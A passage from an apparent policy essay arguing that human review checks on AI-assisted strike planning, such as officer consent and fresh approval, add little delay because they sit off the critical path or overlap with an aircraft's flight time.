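A check delays an attack only if it is on the critical path, the sequence of tasks that determines the earliest possible finish. The usual objection to all these measures, that they slow attacks, therefore holds only for checks on that path. The table applies this to the launcher.

| Measure | When people do the work | Delay to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded-error audit | In exercises | None |
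| Signed settings | Before the operation | None, unless they need changing |
| Logs | The software records during the attack, and people read afterwards | Almost none |
| Rejected options | During review | Perhaps 30 seconds |
| Output cap | While plans wait | Little for urgent targets, but others may escape |
| Consent | Before the weapon's release | Up to the full review time |
| Fresh approval | After a change | A few minutes |

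Only the last four can delay an attack, and software has already saved much more time than they usually need. CSET quotes Admiral Cooper as saying that AI tools can turn work that took hours, and sometimes days, into seconds. If planning time falls from two hours to ten seconds, a ten-minute review uses about 8 per cent of the time saved.

Some of the review can also take place during the attack. In the launcher example, the bomb takes 11 minutes to arrive, and the aircraft spends most of that time flying towards the target. If the aircraft sets off at once and the officer has ten minutes to approve the bomb's release, the attack still takes about 11 minutes. A missile that nobody can recall has to wait for the review before its four-minute flight, so it arrives after about 14 minutes. With full review, the bomb, which is safer for civilians, would therefore also arrive sooner.

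This arrangement ties up an aircraft and may endanger its crew for a strike that the officer then refuses. It also puts pressure on the officer to approve, because the aircraft is already on its way. The aircraft must therefore turn back if no approval arrives. An exercise should test whether officers refuse bad plans as often when the aircraft is a minute from the target as when it is still on the ground.
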